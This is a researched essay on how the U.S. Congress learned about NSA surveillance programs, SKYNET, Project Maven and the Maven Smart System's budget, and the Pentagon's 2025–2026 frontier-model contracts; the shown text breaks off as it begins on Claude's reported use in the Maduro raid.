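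Nobody invited the Justice Department to the meeting, so the eight congressional leaders heard about its objections only from officials who wanted to continue the program despite them. Alberto Gonzales, then the President's counsel, wrote in his notes that the leaders agreed the program should go on. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, the Senate minority leader, later sharply disputed this, and Pelosi's office said she had made her disagreement clear. The Justice Department's inspector general did not try to interview any of the leaders, so the conflict between Gonzales's notes and their recollections remains unresolved.

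The President renewed the program the next day without the Department's approval. Comey then explained the legal problems to him, and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, told him that he might resign. Within a week, probably because of those conversations, the President decided to change some activities and end others that the lawyers considered unsupported. There is no sign that the meeting with Congress restrained him, and Gonzales's account of it gave the White House a reason to continue.

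### After The New York Times story

James Risen and Eric Lichtblau published their story on December 16, 2005. The next day, the President confirmed the wiretapping but not the collection of phone and e-mail records. A report by the U.S. House of Representatives described the story as a leak of a highly classified program. Ron Wyden, who had joined the Senate intelligence committee in 2001, later told the Senate that officials had kept the program from him and nearly all of his colleagues (*In Speech, Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made*, released by his office in 2011).

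Members then argued about whether the administration should have told more of them. Alfred Cumming of the Congressional Research Service compared the reported briefings with the notification law, and the Service suggested that the law may have required briefing more members. Peter Hoekstra, the chair of the House intelligence committee, accused the Service of bias. But Senator Mike DeWine, also a Republican, pointed out that the rule allowing notice to only eight members applied to covert action (Aftergood, 2006). DeWine's reading of the statute was better because the NSA was gathering intelligence, though the administration could still cite the vaguer clause about sensitive sources and methods.

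The Democrats on Hoekstra's committee wrote to the President on March 28, 2006, to protest that the full committee still had not been briefed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *2006 Congressional Debate* (2006). On May 11, USA Today reported that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records. The committee's nine Democrats met that afternoon to discuss the article, and Crooks and Liars' *Memo to Members of the House Democratic Caucus on NSA program* (2006) reprints what they told their colleagues. The same day, 54 members wrote to the President to ask for a special counsel to investigate. Their letter appears in *Members, led by Rep. Lofgren, Renew Call for Special Counsel* (2006), published by Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office. Press coverage had therefore given members some notice of bulk phone-records collection seven years before Snowden, though the government had not confirmed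 it.

Six days later the administration finally briefed all members of both intelligence committees. The President had nominated Hayden to lead the CIA, and the Senate committee was about to question him. *Senator Roberts Convinces White House to Allow Full Intelligence Committee to be Briefed*, from the office of Senator Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, credits him with insisting on the briefing. Representative Jane Harman, the House committee's senior Democrat, complained that it had taken "an endangered nomination" to get this far, according to Fox News' *Intel Panels Hear From NSA Director*.

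The administration also declassified attendance records showing that 31 lawmakers, under 6% of Congress, had attended 30 briefings since 2001. No earlier session had included more than a dozen members, according to the Southeast Missourian's *House, Senate Intelligence Committees Briefed on Surveillance*. Briefing more members also had an advantage for the White House. "When they know about it, they are obligated to be quiet," a senior Republican aide said in the Los Angeles Times, as quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Bush Admin To Brief Lawmakers on NSA* (2006).

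Congress allowed the wiretapping to continue. It passed a temporary law in 2007 and a longer-lasting one in 2008, which let the government intercept foreigners' communications inside the United States under the court's supervision. The 2008 law also ordered a joint review by the inspectors general, who judged that the law gave the government even broader power over international communications than the President had claimed in the program he had acknowledged.

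The inspectors general interviewed about 200 people, though Yoo, former Attorney General John Ashcroft and three other senior figures declined or did not respond. The review gave Congress its first broad independent assessment of whether the program worked. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the program's information had value in some investigations but "generally played a limited role" in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Most of the leads had no connection to terrorism. The CIA's inspector general could not reach a conclusion because the agency had never set up a way to measure how useful the program was. The NSA's inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse.

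These findings came in July 2009, almost eight years after the program began. The relevant committees received a classified version that year, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Partially Declassified Version*. Officials released a redacted copy to the public only in April 2015, because The New York Times had sued, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. releases 6-year-old NSA surveillance report* (2015).

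### Trailblazer and ThinThread

While those briefings continued, a House committee staffer tried to use an inspector general to challenge a different NSA program, Trailblazer, the agency's large project for coping with digital communications. Trailblazer began in fiscal 2000 and relied mostly on commercial technology and outside contractors. The agency chose it over ThinThread, a much smaller system that NSA employees had built to filter and analyze the same kind of traffic. ThinThread's designers said that it cost far less, already worked, and protected Americans' privacy by encrypting their identities.

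Diane Roark had overseen the NSA's budget for the House intelligence committee. In September 2002 she joined three former NSA employees, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, in a complaint to the Department of Defense's inspector general. Thomas Drake, a senior official still at the agency, helped the auditors. The complainants alleged fraud, waste and abuse, including that the NSA's Trailblazer system had wasted large sums and that the agency had disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs. Much of the text of their other two allegations is redacted in the public copy of the inspector general's report, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004).

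The auditors finished in December 2004. In passages made public in 2011, they concluded that the NSA was using resources inefficiently on a system that could not fully exploit the digital intelligence available. They warned that the agency might end up with a less capable system that took longer and cost more. These findings largely supported the complaint about Trailblazer, although the deletions make it hard to tell how far the auditors endorsed ThinThread. The NSA rejected two of their six recommendations and partly accepted the other four. Its director replied that the world's most advanced cryptologic experts had assessed the situation and were confident in the agency's approach.

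The audit was Top Secret, so Roark's side could not use it in public. John Greenewald, who runs an archive of released government documents, requested the inspector general's records on Trailblazer in September 2013 and received a heavily redacted report in March 2016. The redactions include the titles of the findings in the table of contents.

Congress had other evidence that Trailblazer was in trouble. Hayden told senators in 2005 that it was hundreds of millions of dollars over budget. The NSA abandoned the program in 2006, the same year the Baltimore Sun described the dispute over ThinThread. It is hard to say how much the audit or the newspaper contributed to that decision, because the agency had already admitted the overruns.

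The complainants fared badly. In July 2007, FBI agents looking for the source of The New York Times' wiretapping story searched the homes of Roark, Binney, Wiebe and Loomis. Prosecutors charged none of the four. Agents searched Drake's home that November, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act. Days before the trial in June 2011, prosecutors dropped all ten charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding authorized use of a computer. He received a year's probation.

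Roark was an unusual complainant because overseeing the NSA had been her job. She had a clearance, technical knowledge and years of access to the agency's managers, but she could not persuade the agency or her own committee to change course. She ended up using a hotline open to any government employee.

### A classified paper in a guarded room

USA Today reported on the NSA's collection of phone records in May 2006. Within two weeks, the surveillance court approved the collection on a new legal basis, Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the government obtain business records relevant to a national security investigation. The phone records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Officials argued that the whole collection was relevant because the NSA could not know in advance which numbers would matter.

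Section 215 would expire unless Congress renewed it, so officials needed votes for a power whose main use, bulk collection, was secret. By December 2008 they had given the original application and court order to the intelligence and judiciary committees of both houses. Michael Leiter described the program at a closed hearing in October 2009, in *NSA Joint Statement Before the House*. That December, Assistant Attorney General Ronald Weich sent the House intelligence committee *Report on the National Security Agency's Bulk Collection Programs* (2009), a classified paper written for members generally. Both intelligence committees let their colleagues read it before Congress extended the section in February 2010.

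The Department of Justice (2011) sent both committees an updated version on February 2, 2011. Officials explained in five pages that court orders, generally lasting 90 days, covered records of "substantially all of the telephone calls handled by the companies", including calls made entirely within the United States. The NSA could keep the records for five years, but analysts could search them only by using a number they had reason to link to particular foreign targets. A second program collected similar information about e-mails.

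A member who read the paper would have learned that the program existed, what it was for and roughly how large it was. The paper was less informative about results. Officials called the programs important and unique, and to show why they were needed, cited the case of a September 11 hijacker whose calls the NSA had intercepted without realizing he was in California. The published text, which has some deletions, contains no example of a plot that the phone records had stopped. Officials acknowledged "technical compliance problems and human implementation errors" discovered in 2009, but kept the details for the committees.

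Members could read the paper only in a secure room in the intelligence committee's offices, during a limited period and with committee staff present. They could not copy it or take their notes away. Cleared staff who worked for the intelligence and judiciary committees or the party leaders could also read it, but members' own aides could not. The Department also asked the committee leaders to make sure members understood how sensitive the information was.

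Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to colleagues on February 8, 2011, to tell them about the updated paper. Her House counterpart, Mike Rogers, sent no such letter, according to emptywheel. Representative Justin Amash, a Republican elected in 2010, said the House committee had confirmed that it did not tell members outside the committee about the paper. "Nobody I've spoken to in my legislative class remembers seeing any such document," he said, Common Dreams (2013) reports. Members elected in 2010 had also missed the 2009 version because they were not yet in Congress.

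Rogers answered that he had held classified briefings and invited every member, according to his statement in emptywheel's *Mike Rogers Says 4 Briefings Recently Makes Up for Withholding Information* (2013). His committee's spokeswoman added that the paper did not fully explain the programs by itself, while the briefings covered everything in it and more, according to International Business Times' *NSA FISA Surveillance Programs*. Briefings may well have explained the programs better, since members could ask questions, but a member who did not already know that a secret program depended on the vote had little reason to attend. Amash suspected that the committee had withheld the paper to protect the renewal, though he offered no proof of that motive.

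The House passed the four-year renewal in May 2011 by 250 votes to 153. By emptywheel's count, 65 of the yes votes came from members who had not received adequate notice. The renewal would have failed if all 65 had voted no, but that was unlikely even with adequate notice, since many informed members also voted yes.

### Hints on the Senate floor

Wyden objected to the classified material he had read, but secrecy rules kept him from telling voters why. On May 26, 2011, he warned the Senate that when Americans discovered how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry." He said it was almost as if there were two Patriot Acts, and that many members had not read "the one that matters."

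Senator Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, a Colorado Democrat on the same committee, proposed making the Attorney General publish the official interpretation of the PATRIOT Act without describing any particular program. *Amendment Requires Government to End Practice of Secretly Interpreting Law* (2011), from Wyden's office, lists two more sponsors. They set the amendment aside when Feinstein promised a hearing. Most members had no staff cleared to read the interpretation, and those who read it themselves could not debate it openly, according to Techdirt's *Senators Reveal That Feds Have Secretly Reinterpreted The PATRIOT Act* (2011).

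Udall went further than Wyden, warning publicly that week of "unfettered" access to bulk data such as "a cellphone company's phone records", according to a Wired article reposted by Infowarrior as *There's a Secret Patriot Act, Senator Says*. An outside critic quoted in the same article guessed correctly that the secret was "some kind of bulk collection". But a Justice Department official who testified about the law that March had given more ordinary examples, such as hotel, car-rental and driver's license records. A member of Congress without access to the secret orders would have had trouble choosing between Udall's description and the Department's.

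In March 2012 Wyden and Udall repeated the warning in a letter to the Attorney General and said the operation was less crucial to national security than officials maintained. Common Dreams' *Senators Attack Government's Use of Patriot Act* (2012) covered the letter, but nothing changed. The two senators had told outsiders where to look, but nobody could raise an effective alarm without a document to prove the claim.

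The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, so Wyden could have described the program on the Senate floor without going to jail. But the Senate could have disciplined him and taken away his seat on the Intelligence Committee, and with it his access to the other classified information the committee receives.

### Clapper's answer

At a televised hearing on March 12, 2013, Wyden directly asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA was collecting "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly."

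Senator Ron Wyden sent the question to James Clapper's office a day before asking it and afterwards gave the office a chance to correct the answer, according to his office's *Wyden Statement Responding to Director Clapper's Statements About Collection on Americans* (2013). PolitiFact's *James Clapper's Testimony One Year Later* notes that Wyden said he would not have asked the question if Clapper's staff had objected. The answer was not publicly corrected until the program leaked.

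In a letter to Feinstein on June 21, Clapper (2013) apologized for a "clearly erroneous" answer. He said he had been thinking about the collection of what people say and write, under a different law that Congress had recently renewed, and "simply didn't think of Section 215". He added that his staff had acknowledged the error to Wyden's staff soon after the hearing, but that he could correct it openly only once the program was declassified. His explanation is harder to accept because his office had received the question, including the words "any type of data at all", the day before the hearing, though someone could make such a mistake late in a long hearing.

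Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, also blamed the committee. In *The Clapper "Lie," and the Senate Intelligence Committee*, he argued that Clapper could not have meant to deceive the senators, because they already knew the truth, but the senators had left the public with a false answer. Aftergood suggested that the committee could have announced that the hearing record contained errors without disclosing any secret.

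Aftergood was probably right about the committee, but other legislators also heard Clapper's denial. House members who had never seen the classified paper had as little reason as any voter to doubt it. Snowden later said that Clapper's statements had helped motivate him to leak the documents, according to KPBS's *Clapper Apologizes for Answer on NSA's Data* (2013).

### The agencies' reply and the 2015 reforms

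The first stories from Snowden's documents appeared on June 5 and 6, 2013. In *NSA Surveillance Leaks*, the Congressional Research Service tried to clear up confusion between the two programs they revealed. One collected phone records in bulk, and the other collected the content of foreigners' communications from internet companies, under the law Clapper said he had been thinking of.

Officials replied that Congress had known, because they had repeatedly briefed the intelligence and judiciary committees, handed over court orders and reported the compliance failures of 2009. In an argument quoted by emptywheel, the administration said it had also made a description of the phone-records program available to "all Members of Congress", and that Congress had then renewed Section 215 without changing it. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, agreed that senators had had every opportunity to find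 out.

This reply was largely accurate for the four committees. Wyden's warnings confirm it, since he could hardly have hinted at something he did not know. But the claim about all members was wrong for 2011. International Business Times' *NSA FISA Metadata Program* points out that House members elected in 2010 had voted without seeing either version of the paper.

The administration also argued that if Congress renews a law knowing how courts interpret it, courts may presume that Congress accepts the interpretation. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, rejected that argument for Section 215 in a passage quoted by Techdirt. The board concluded that the statute let only the FBI obtain records for its investigations and did not authorize the NSA to collect anything.

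In July 2013, once members could discuss the program openly, Amash and John Conyers, a Michigan Democrat, proposed cutting off money for the bulk collection. The House narrowly rejected their amendment, 217 to 205. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorized the program. In June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, by 338 to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate.

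The act ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Phone companies would keep the records, and the government could request those connected to a specific number or other identifier if the surveillance court approved. The act also required the government to publish the court's significant opinions, or at least summaries of them, which partly met a request Wyden and Udall had made in 2011.

Snowden's documents also included the secret intelligence budget. In August 2013, the Washington Post published parts of it, which requested $52.6 billion for fiscal 2013, including $10.8 billion for the NSA. Since 2007, the government had published little more than the yearly total. The intelligence committees already had the full classified budget, so the leak was mostly news to voters and to members of Congress who had never gone to read it.

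### SKYNET

One leaked document described in some detail SKYNET, an NSA effort to use machine learning to find al-Qaeda couriers from the records of mobile phones in Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the document, 20 slides that NSA analysts prepared in June 2012. The analysts had the phone identifiers of seven known couriers and wanted to find other people who "behave similarly". They looked for similar patterns of travel and phone use among about 55 million phone identifiers that had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan, whether or not a phone had ever contacted a known suspect.

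The analysts described each phone's behavior with 80 measurements and trained a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. To test it, they left out one courier at a time, trained the software on the others and checked whether it could pick out the one left out. They compared the couriers with 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phone identifiers and assumed none belonged to a target.

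When set to miss half of the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. Adding training examples from intelligence reports that mentioned couriers reduced this to 0.008%. Applied to 55 million phones, even these low rates would produce about 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms. Critics of TIA had raised the same problem ten years earlier.

When the analysts ran the improved version on all 55 million, 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were ones the NSA was already monitoring, which they considered encouraging. But the highest-scoring person who had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore was Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The slides label him a member of a terrorist group, according to a university's catalog entry for the National Security Agency's *SKYNET* (2012). He denied being a member. A reporter who travels to interview militants might well have similar phone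 records to a courier.

Patrick Ball, a data scientist who studies human rights abuses, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the software. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* repeats his criticism. Testing on seven couriers could not establish reliable error rates, but the headline goes beyond the NSA slides, which present preliminary results and do not show that anyone used the scores to choose targets for attack.

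The slides also do not show whether the NSA told anyone in Congress. Their marking allowed the agency to share them with its partners in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Softpedia's *NSA experiment tracks over 55 million phones* names Harvard and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as partners in the wider project. The NSA could reasonably have decided that an experiment on foreign phone records it already held was not significant enough to report. A committee that knew only that the NSA collected the records would then have had no particular reason to ask for the error rates.

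## How did Congress and the public learn about Project Maven?

In 2017, the Department of Defense announced Project Maven, which would use AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone video, and Congress authorized money for it the same year. Maven was therefore never secret in the way the NSA's phone-records program was. But the public did not know until March 2018 that Google was building some of the software. Thousands of Google employees then signed a protest letter. Maven has since grown into a system that US commanders use to choose and strike targets, and part of its cost is now in the classified budget of an intelligence agency.

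### The memo of April 2017

On April 26, 2017, Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, signed an unclassified memo creating a team to speed up the Department of Defense's use of machine learning. The memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), directed the team to start with drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. The team would organize people to label objects in the video, develop or buy software to recognize them, find the computing power to run it, and build it into existing military systems in 90-day "sprints". At first the software would detect objects, sort them into types and alert an analyst.

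Work also set out plans in the memo to expand the program beyond drone video. The team was to bring similar technology to other kinds of defense intelligence next, and take over the AI projects already under way there.

Work addressed the memo to more than a dozen offices and groups of officials, including the Department's inspector general, its director of operational testing and its assistant secretary for legislative affairs, who handles relations with Congress. Including the assistant secretary suggests that Work was not hiding Maven from the people who answer legislators' questions, though it did not amount to notifying Congress. He did not give a cost, name a company or say how accurate the software had to be before anyone relied on it. He wanted monthly progress reports sent only to him, the first within five days.

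A little over six months after the announcement, the Department also said publicly that intelligence analysts were using the software for drone strikes against the Islamic State somewhere in the Middle East, according to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018). By the end of 2017, a legislator who followed defense news could have known that Maven existed, what it was for and that the military was using it in combat.

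### From labeling video to planning strikes

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded more video than the military's analysts could watch. Maven's first software scanned drone video and marked what it recognized, such as a person, a vehicle or a weapon, for an analyst to check.

The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies, does much more. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes it as the Department's main AI software platform and one product of the wider Maven program. It combines drone and satellite video, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on a single map. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources.

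Image-recognition models mark possible targets on the screen with yellow boxes. When a user selects one, the system proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, accounting for distance, fuel and time needed. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Newer versions also include language models that answer analysts' questions.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. But the result comes from exercises and measures speed and staffing, so it is little help in estimating how often Maven misidentifies things in a real war.

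### Maven in the budget

Maven has been in the public defense budget since fiscal 2018, but the heading has changed repeatedly.

| Fiscal year | Amount | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $16 million authorized | Inside a line for rapid prototyping |
| 2019 | $109 million requested; $93.1 million authorized | Largest item in a different line |
| 2020 | $221.2 million requested for research | Its own program element, "Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team" |
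| 2021 | $250.1 million requested | A new element with "Software Pilot Program" added to the name |
| 2025 | $103 million planned | "Mission Command Applications", which pays for the Maven Smart System and related work |
| 2026 | $240 million planned | The same |
| 2027 | More than $2 billion requested | The same |

*Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Programs Get Huge Boost in the NDAA* (Cassano, 2018) is the source for the amounts authorized for 2018 and 2019, and it reports that Congress fully funded the 2019 request. Inside Defense, a trade publication, put that request at $109 million, $16 million more than Congress authorized. The two figures probably count different accounts, because the Department pays for Maven's research, operations and equipment separately.

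Maven became much easier to find in the fiscal 2020 budget. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) listed it under its own program element. A congressional aide could have learned from this page that Maven had expanded beyond drones to include captured enemy material, acoustic intelligence, infrared sensors and publicly available information.

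A year later, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2020) moved Maven to another element, whose number differed by one digit. The amount rose from $221.2 million to $250.1 million, and officials attributed the increase to the Department's "realization of the importance of AI". The total request had probably not grown, however. The earlier page had also listed $20.8 million for operations and $8.2 million for procurement, for a total of $250.3 million. The new element belonged to a pilot category that pays for research, procurement and operations together, and officials listed no Maven money elsewhere.

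Each move also erased the program's spending history from its budget page. Both pages show zero for all earlier years because the money had been under other headings. Officials gave the old element's number on the 2020 page, but on the 2021 page they named only the broad budget category the money came from. Their forecasts were also poor. In February 2019 they expected to need about $45 million for research in fiscal 2021, but a year later they asked for more than five times as much.

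Neither page gives an error rate. The 2020 page lists five performance measures: time, money, realism, fidelity and transition. Officials defined fidelity as unity of effort across defense intelligence, not as accuracy. On the 2021 page, they reported that 40 military sites were using the software to detect and locate people, vehicles and buildings.

### Did the public detail end in 2022?

In April 2022 Vice Admiral Robert Sharp, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), announced that the agency would take over part of Maven. The NGA analyzes satellite and aerial imagery. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's flagship AI effort, Project Maven, moves to NGA* (2022), Sharp pointed his audience to the budget request the White House had sent to Congress a month earlier. C4ISRNet's *Intelligence agency takes over Project Maven, the Pentagon's signature AI scheme* (2022)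 reported that the NGA would become responsible for the labeled data, the algorithms and their testing. Other parts would go to the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office.

Congress delayed the second of these moves, apparently unintentionally. It had not passed a full budget by October, and the stopgap law that kept the government open did not fund new arrangements of this kind. A senior official at the AI office said the stopgap law was the only thing preventing the whole transition, according to *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022).

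Public budget detail largely did end for the NGA's share of Maven. The agency's budget is classified, so cleared members and staff can read it but the public cannot. Poulson's *Budgets Confirm Tech Inquiry's Reporting on Scope of Project Maven* found that a later public budget document described Maven's work at some length but did not name the NGA, referring instead to "various classified mission partners". This was odd, because the agency had announced its role itself. Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* reports that the agency also declared "NGA Maven" a program of record, a formally approved program with a lasting place in the budget, in November 2023.

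The AI office's share stayed in public documents, but under names few people would think to look for. DefenseScoop's *Fiscal 2025 budget docs reveal how Project Maven is still evolving* traced Maven money to a project related to "AI/ML Scaffolding". By the fiscal 2027 request, money for the Maven Smart System was under "Mission Command Applications". DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) found that more than $1.5 billion of that request would give more military users access to the system. The Department also planned to request over $1.9 billion a year under the same heading through fiscal 2031.

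The public can therefore see roughly what the Department pays for the platform, but not what the NGA spends on the algorithms that recognize objects in images. The platform's cost also depends on what is included. CSIS's figure of $2.3 billion for fiscal 2027, for example, includes a second system for managing battles.

### Google's subcontract

Neither Work's memo nor the two budget pages named a company. On March 6, 2018, the technology site Gizmodo reported that Google was working on Maven. The Intercept reported the same day that Google's contract ran through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Virginia, and that this kept the relationship out of public view. Google confirmed that it was working with the Defense Department (Vanian, 2018, *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*).

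A Google spokesperson said that the technology flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". The claim about human review was consistent with the Department's description of Maven, but the claim about non-offensive use was hard to defend because the Department had already said that analysts were using Maven for drone strikes. The Department's fiscal 2020 budget page later listed "Automatic Target Recognition" among the program's plans.

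Castelino (2018) reports in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that in April about 4,000 employees signed a letter telling Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war". Nearly a dozen employees resigned, and more than 700 academics signed their own letter. In June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the contract. Google had won the contract in September 2017 and would continue the work until it expired in March 2019.

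Several people with knowledge of Greene's announcement told The Intercept about it. The day before, The Intercept had published new details of the contract. Google's executives had played the contract down as worth only $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. The Department later requested about that much for all of Maven in fiscal 2020, so Google was probably too optimistic about its own share. Even so, its estimate was closer to Maven's future size than the Department's 2019 forecasts were.

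### What Congress already knew

The best evidence that Congress knew about Maven before the Google story is the $16 million for it in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018, which became law three months earlier. But most members who voted for the act had probably never heard of Maven, because the sum was tiny for a defense bill and was inside a line for rapid prototyping.

In June 2018, at the height of the protest, appropriators in both houses proposed giving Maven more money than the Department had requested. Inside Defense reported that the Senate's defense subcommittee wanted to add $150 million to the $109 million request, more than doubling it, and that the House Appropriations Committee wanted to add $80 million. Legislators would hardly have proposed these increases for a program they had just discovered and disliked, so the appropriators evidently knew what Maven was for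 and supported it despite the controversy.

Committees learned more in early July, when the Department sent Congress two requests to move money between programs, partly to build Maven's algorithms into Air Force systems. Inside Defense obtained the requests, which would have shifted about $33 million to Air Force programs.

It is less clear whether anyone in Congress knew about Google's involvement. A committee could have asked the Department who was doing the work, but no public evidence shows that one did. For most people, the news in March 2018 was that Google was involved and that its employees objected. The press coverage worked as a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, but the company responded rather than Congress. Google withdrew, while Congress, which had ended most of TIA after a similar outcry, authorized nearly six times as much for Maven as it had the year before.

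### The inspector general's evaluation

The Department's inspector general finished a first evaluation of Maven in November 2019, more than two years after Work's memo, but that report is classified. The office then decided on its own to do a follow-up. The public version of that second report, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022), has many redactions.

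The evaluators asked whether Maven's managers and two Army organizations had monitored the contractors as federal rules required. They examined four contracts and one research agreement that the Army and the Maven team awarded between September 2018 and February 2020. Three contracts went to ECS Federal, the company through which Google had worked. The fourth went to MORSE Corporation, and the research agreement went to Carnegie Mellon University and partner institutions. The evaluators read work statements, invoices and progress reports and interviewed officials remotely, because pandemic rules prevented visits.

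The evaluators found that the Maven team had followed the rules and supervised its contractors closely. Managers met contractors every week, reviewed their finances and checked how each new version of the algorithms performed. But the team had never written its methods down, and the evaluators worried that the knowledge would be lost when staff left or when Maven moved to a new "mission owner". They did not name the new owner, but the NGA's director announced his agency's role three months later. The team produced written procedures before the report came out, and the Department's acquisition office agreed to consider whether other programs should copy them.

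This was useful advice on management, but it did not address the concerns of Google's employees. Although the evaluators reported that officials checked the algorithms' performance, they did not give the results or assess how commanders used the output in strikes. They also could not have learned much about Google's subcontract, which predated every award they examined. The classified 2019 evaluation may have covered some of this, and cleared members of the defense committees could ask to read it.

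The report also gave an incomplete account of who was building Maven. According to CSIS, Palantir stepped in shortly after Google withdrew in 2018 and has been the program's main industry partner since. Yet Palantir received none of the five awards. It may have worked under another company's contract, as Google had, or under one the evaluators did not examine.

### A program of record

Palantir's role has been public for some time. In May 2024 the Department signed a five-year contract with the company for the Maven Smart System, worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. The original contract covered five of the military's 11 combatant commands, which direct operations in a region or a field such as transport. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every command was using the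 system by March 2026.

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the Department to make the Maven system a program of record by the end of September. DefenseScoop and several other news organizations obtained his memo. The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* noted that the decision would secure long-term funding for Palantir. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) explains that a program of record has a dedicated budget line and a place in the Department's five-year spending plan. This should make Maven easier for Congress to track, since Congress has had to follow it from one budget heading to another. Feinberg also promised "clear lines of accountability", though he meant accountability within the Department.

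The memo is the clearest public account of who runs the system. Feinberg moved its administration and oversight from the NGA to a program office inside the Chief Digital and AI Office. The under secretary for research and engineering would take over the NGA's authority to approve the system for use on military networks, and purchases would go through an existing Army agreement. The program may move again, because Feinberg asked for a study of whether it should join a new office for connecting sensors, weapons and commanders across the armed services.

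DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that the Department declined to comment on whether the change might disrupt operations, citing operational security. Four of the 11 commands confirmed they had received the memo, and two of those said they expected no problems. Most of the other commands referred the question to the Department, as did Palantir.

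The Department has applied operational secrecy selectively, though such secrecy is a reasonable concern during a war. That same month its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, publicly demonstrated the system, from detecting a target to choosing a weapon. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that a department so worried about security would not post videos of its strikes on Iran every day. The official also thought Stanley's demonstration had given viewers the false impression that AI was running the war. Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher who once worked at the Pentagon, said the system was getting into "things that Congress would want to have more oversight on".

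Officials have been more willing to give figures that show success. In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior research official, said the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. Stanley said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Neither gave a figure for mistaken identifications. Stanley also said the Department was extending the system to logistics, supply chains and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). If so, Maven's cost will become harder to separate from the military's other operating costs.

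It is unclear whether the Department met Feinberg's September deadline or what will happen to the NGA's part of Maven. Katrina Manson, a journalist whose book on the program draws on more than 200 interviews, said that, as she reads the memo, the NGA's part should not change. If she is right, the algorithms that label people and vehicles would remain in the NGA's classified budget, while the platform that displays their results gets its own public budget line.

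## How has Congress learned about military use of frontier models?

By 2025 the Department of Defense wanted AI to do more than the image recognition Project Maven had started with, so it began buying access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time, from the companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Department announced most of these purchases itself but disclosed few of the contract terms. Information about how the military used the models, and what went wrong, came mainly from journalists with anonymous sources. Members of Congress have usually responded with letters, and one senator who wrote twice complained that the Department still refused to answer.

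### The 2025 contracts

In 2025 the Department announced contracts with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Department was buying language models, cloud computing and "agentic workflows", in which a model carries out a multi-step task. Soon afterwards the Department revealed plans for GenAI.mil, a generative AI tool for millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors.

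Legislators could learn from the announcements that the contracts existed and would cost at most $800 million. The contracts' purpose was harder to determine, because a general-purpose model can draft a memo or help plan a raid, and one contract may cover both. The notification laws did not help, because they do not cover ordinary software purchases.

### Claude and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

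On January 3, 2026, US special operations forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. On February 13, the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Anthropic's Claude model in the operation. According to Reuters' *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026), the Journal's sources said the military had obtained Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, Maven's main contractor. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, but Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) confirmed Claude's use in the operation with two sources of its own.

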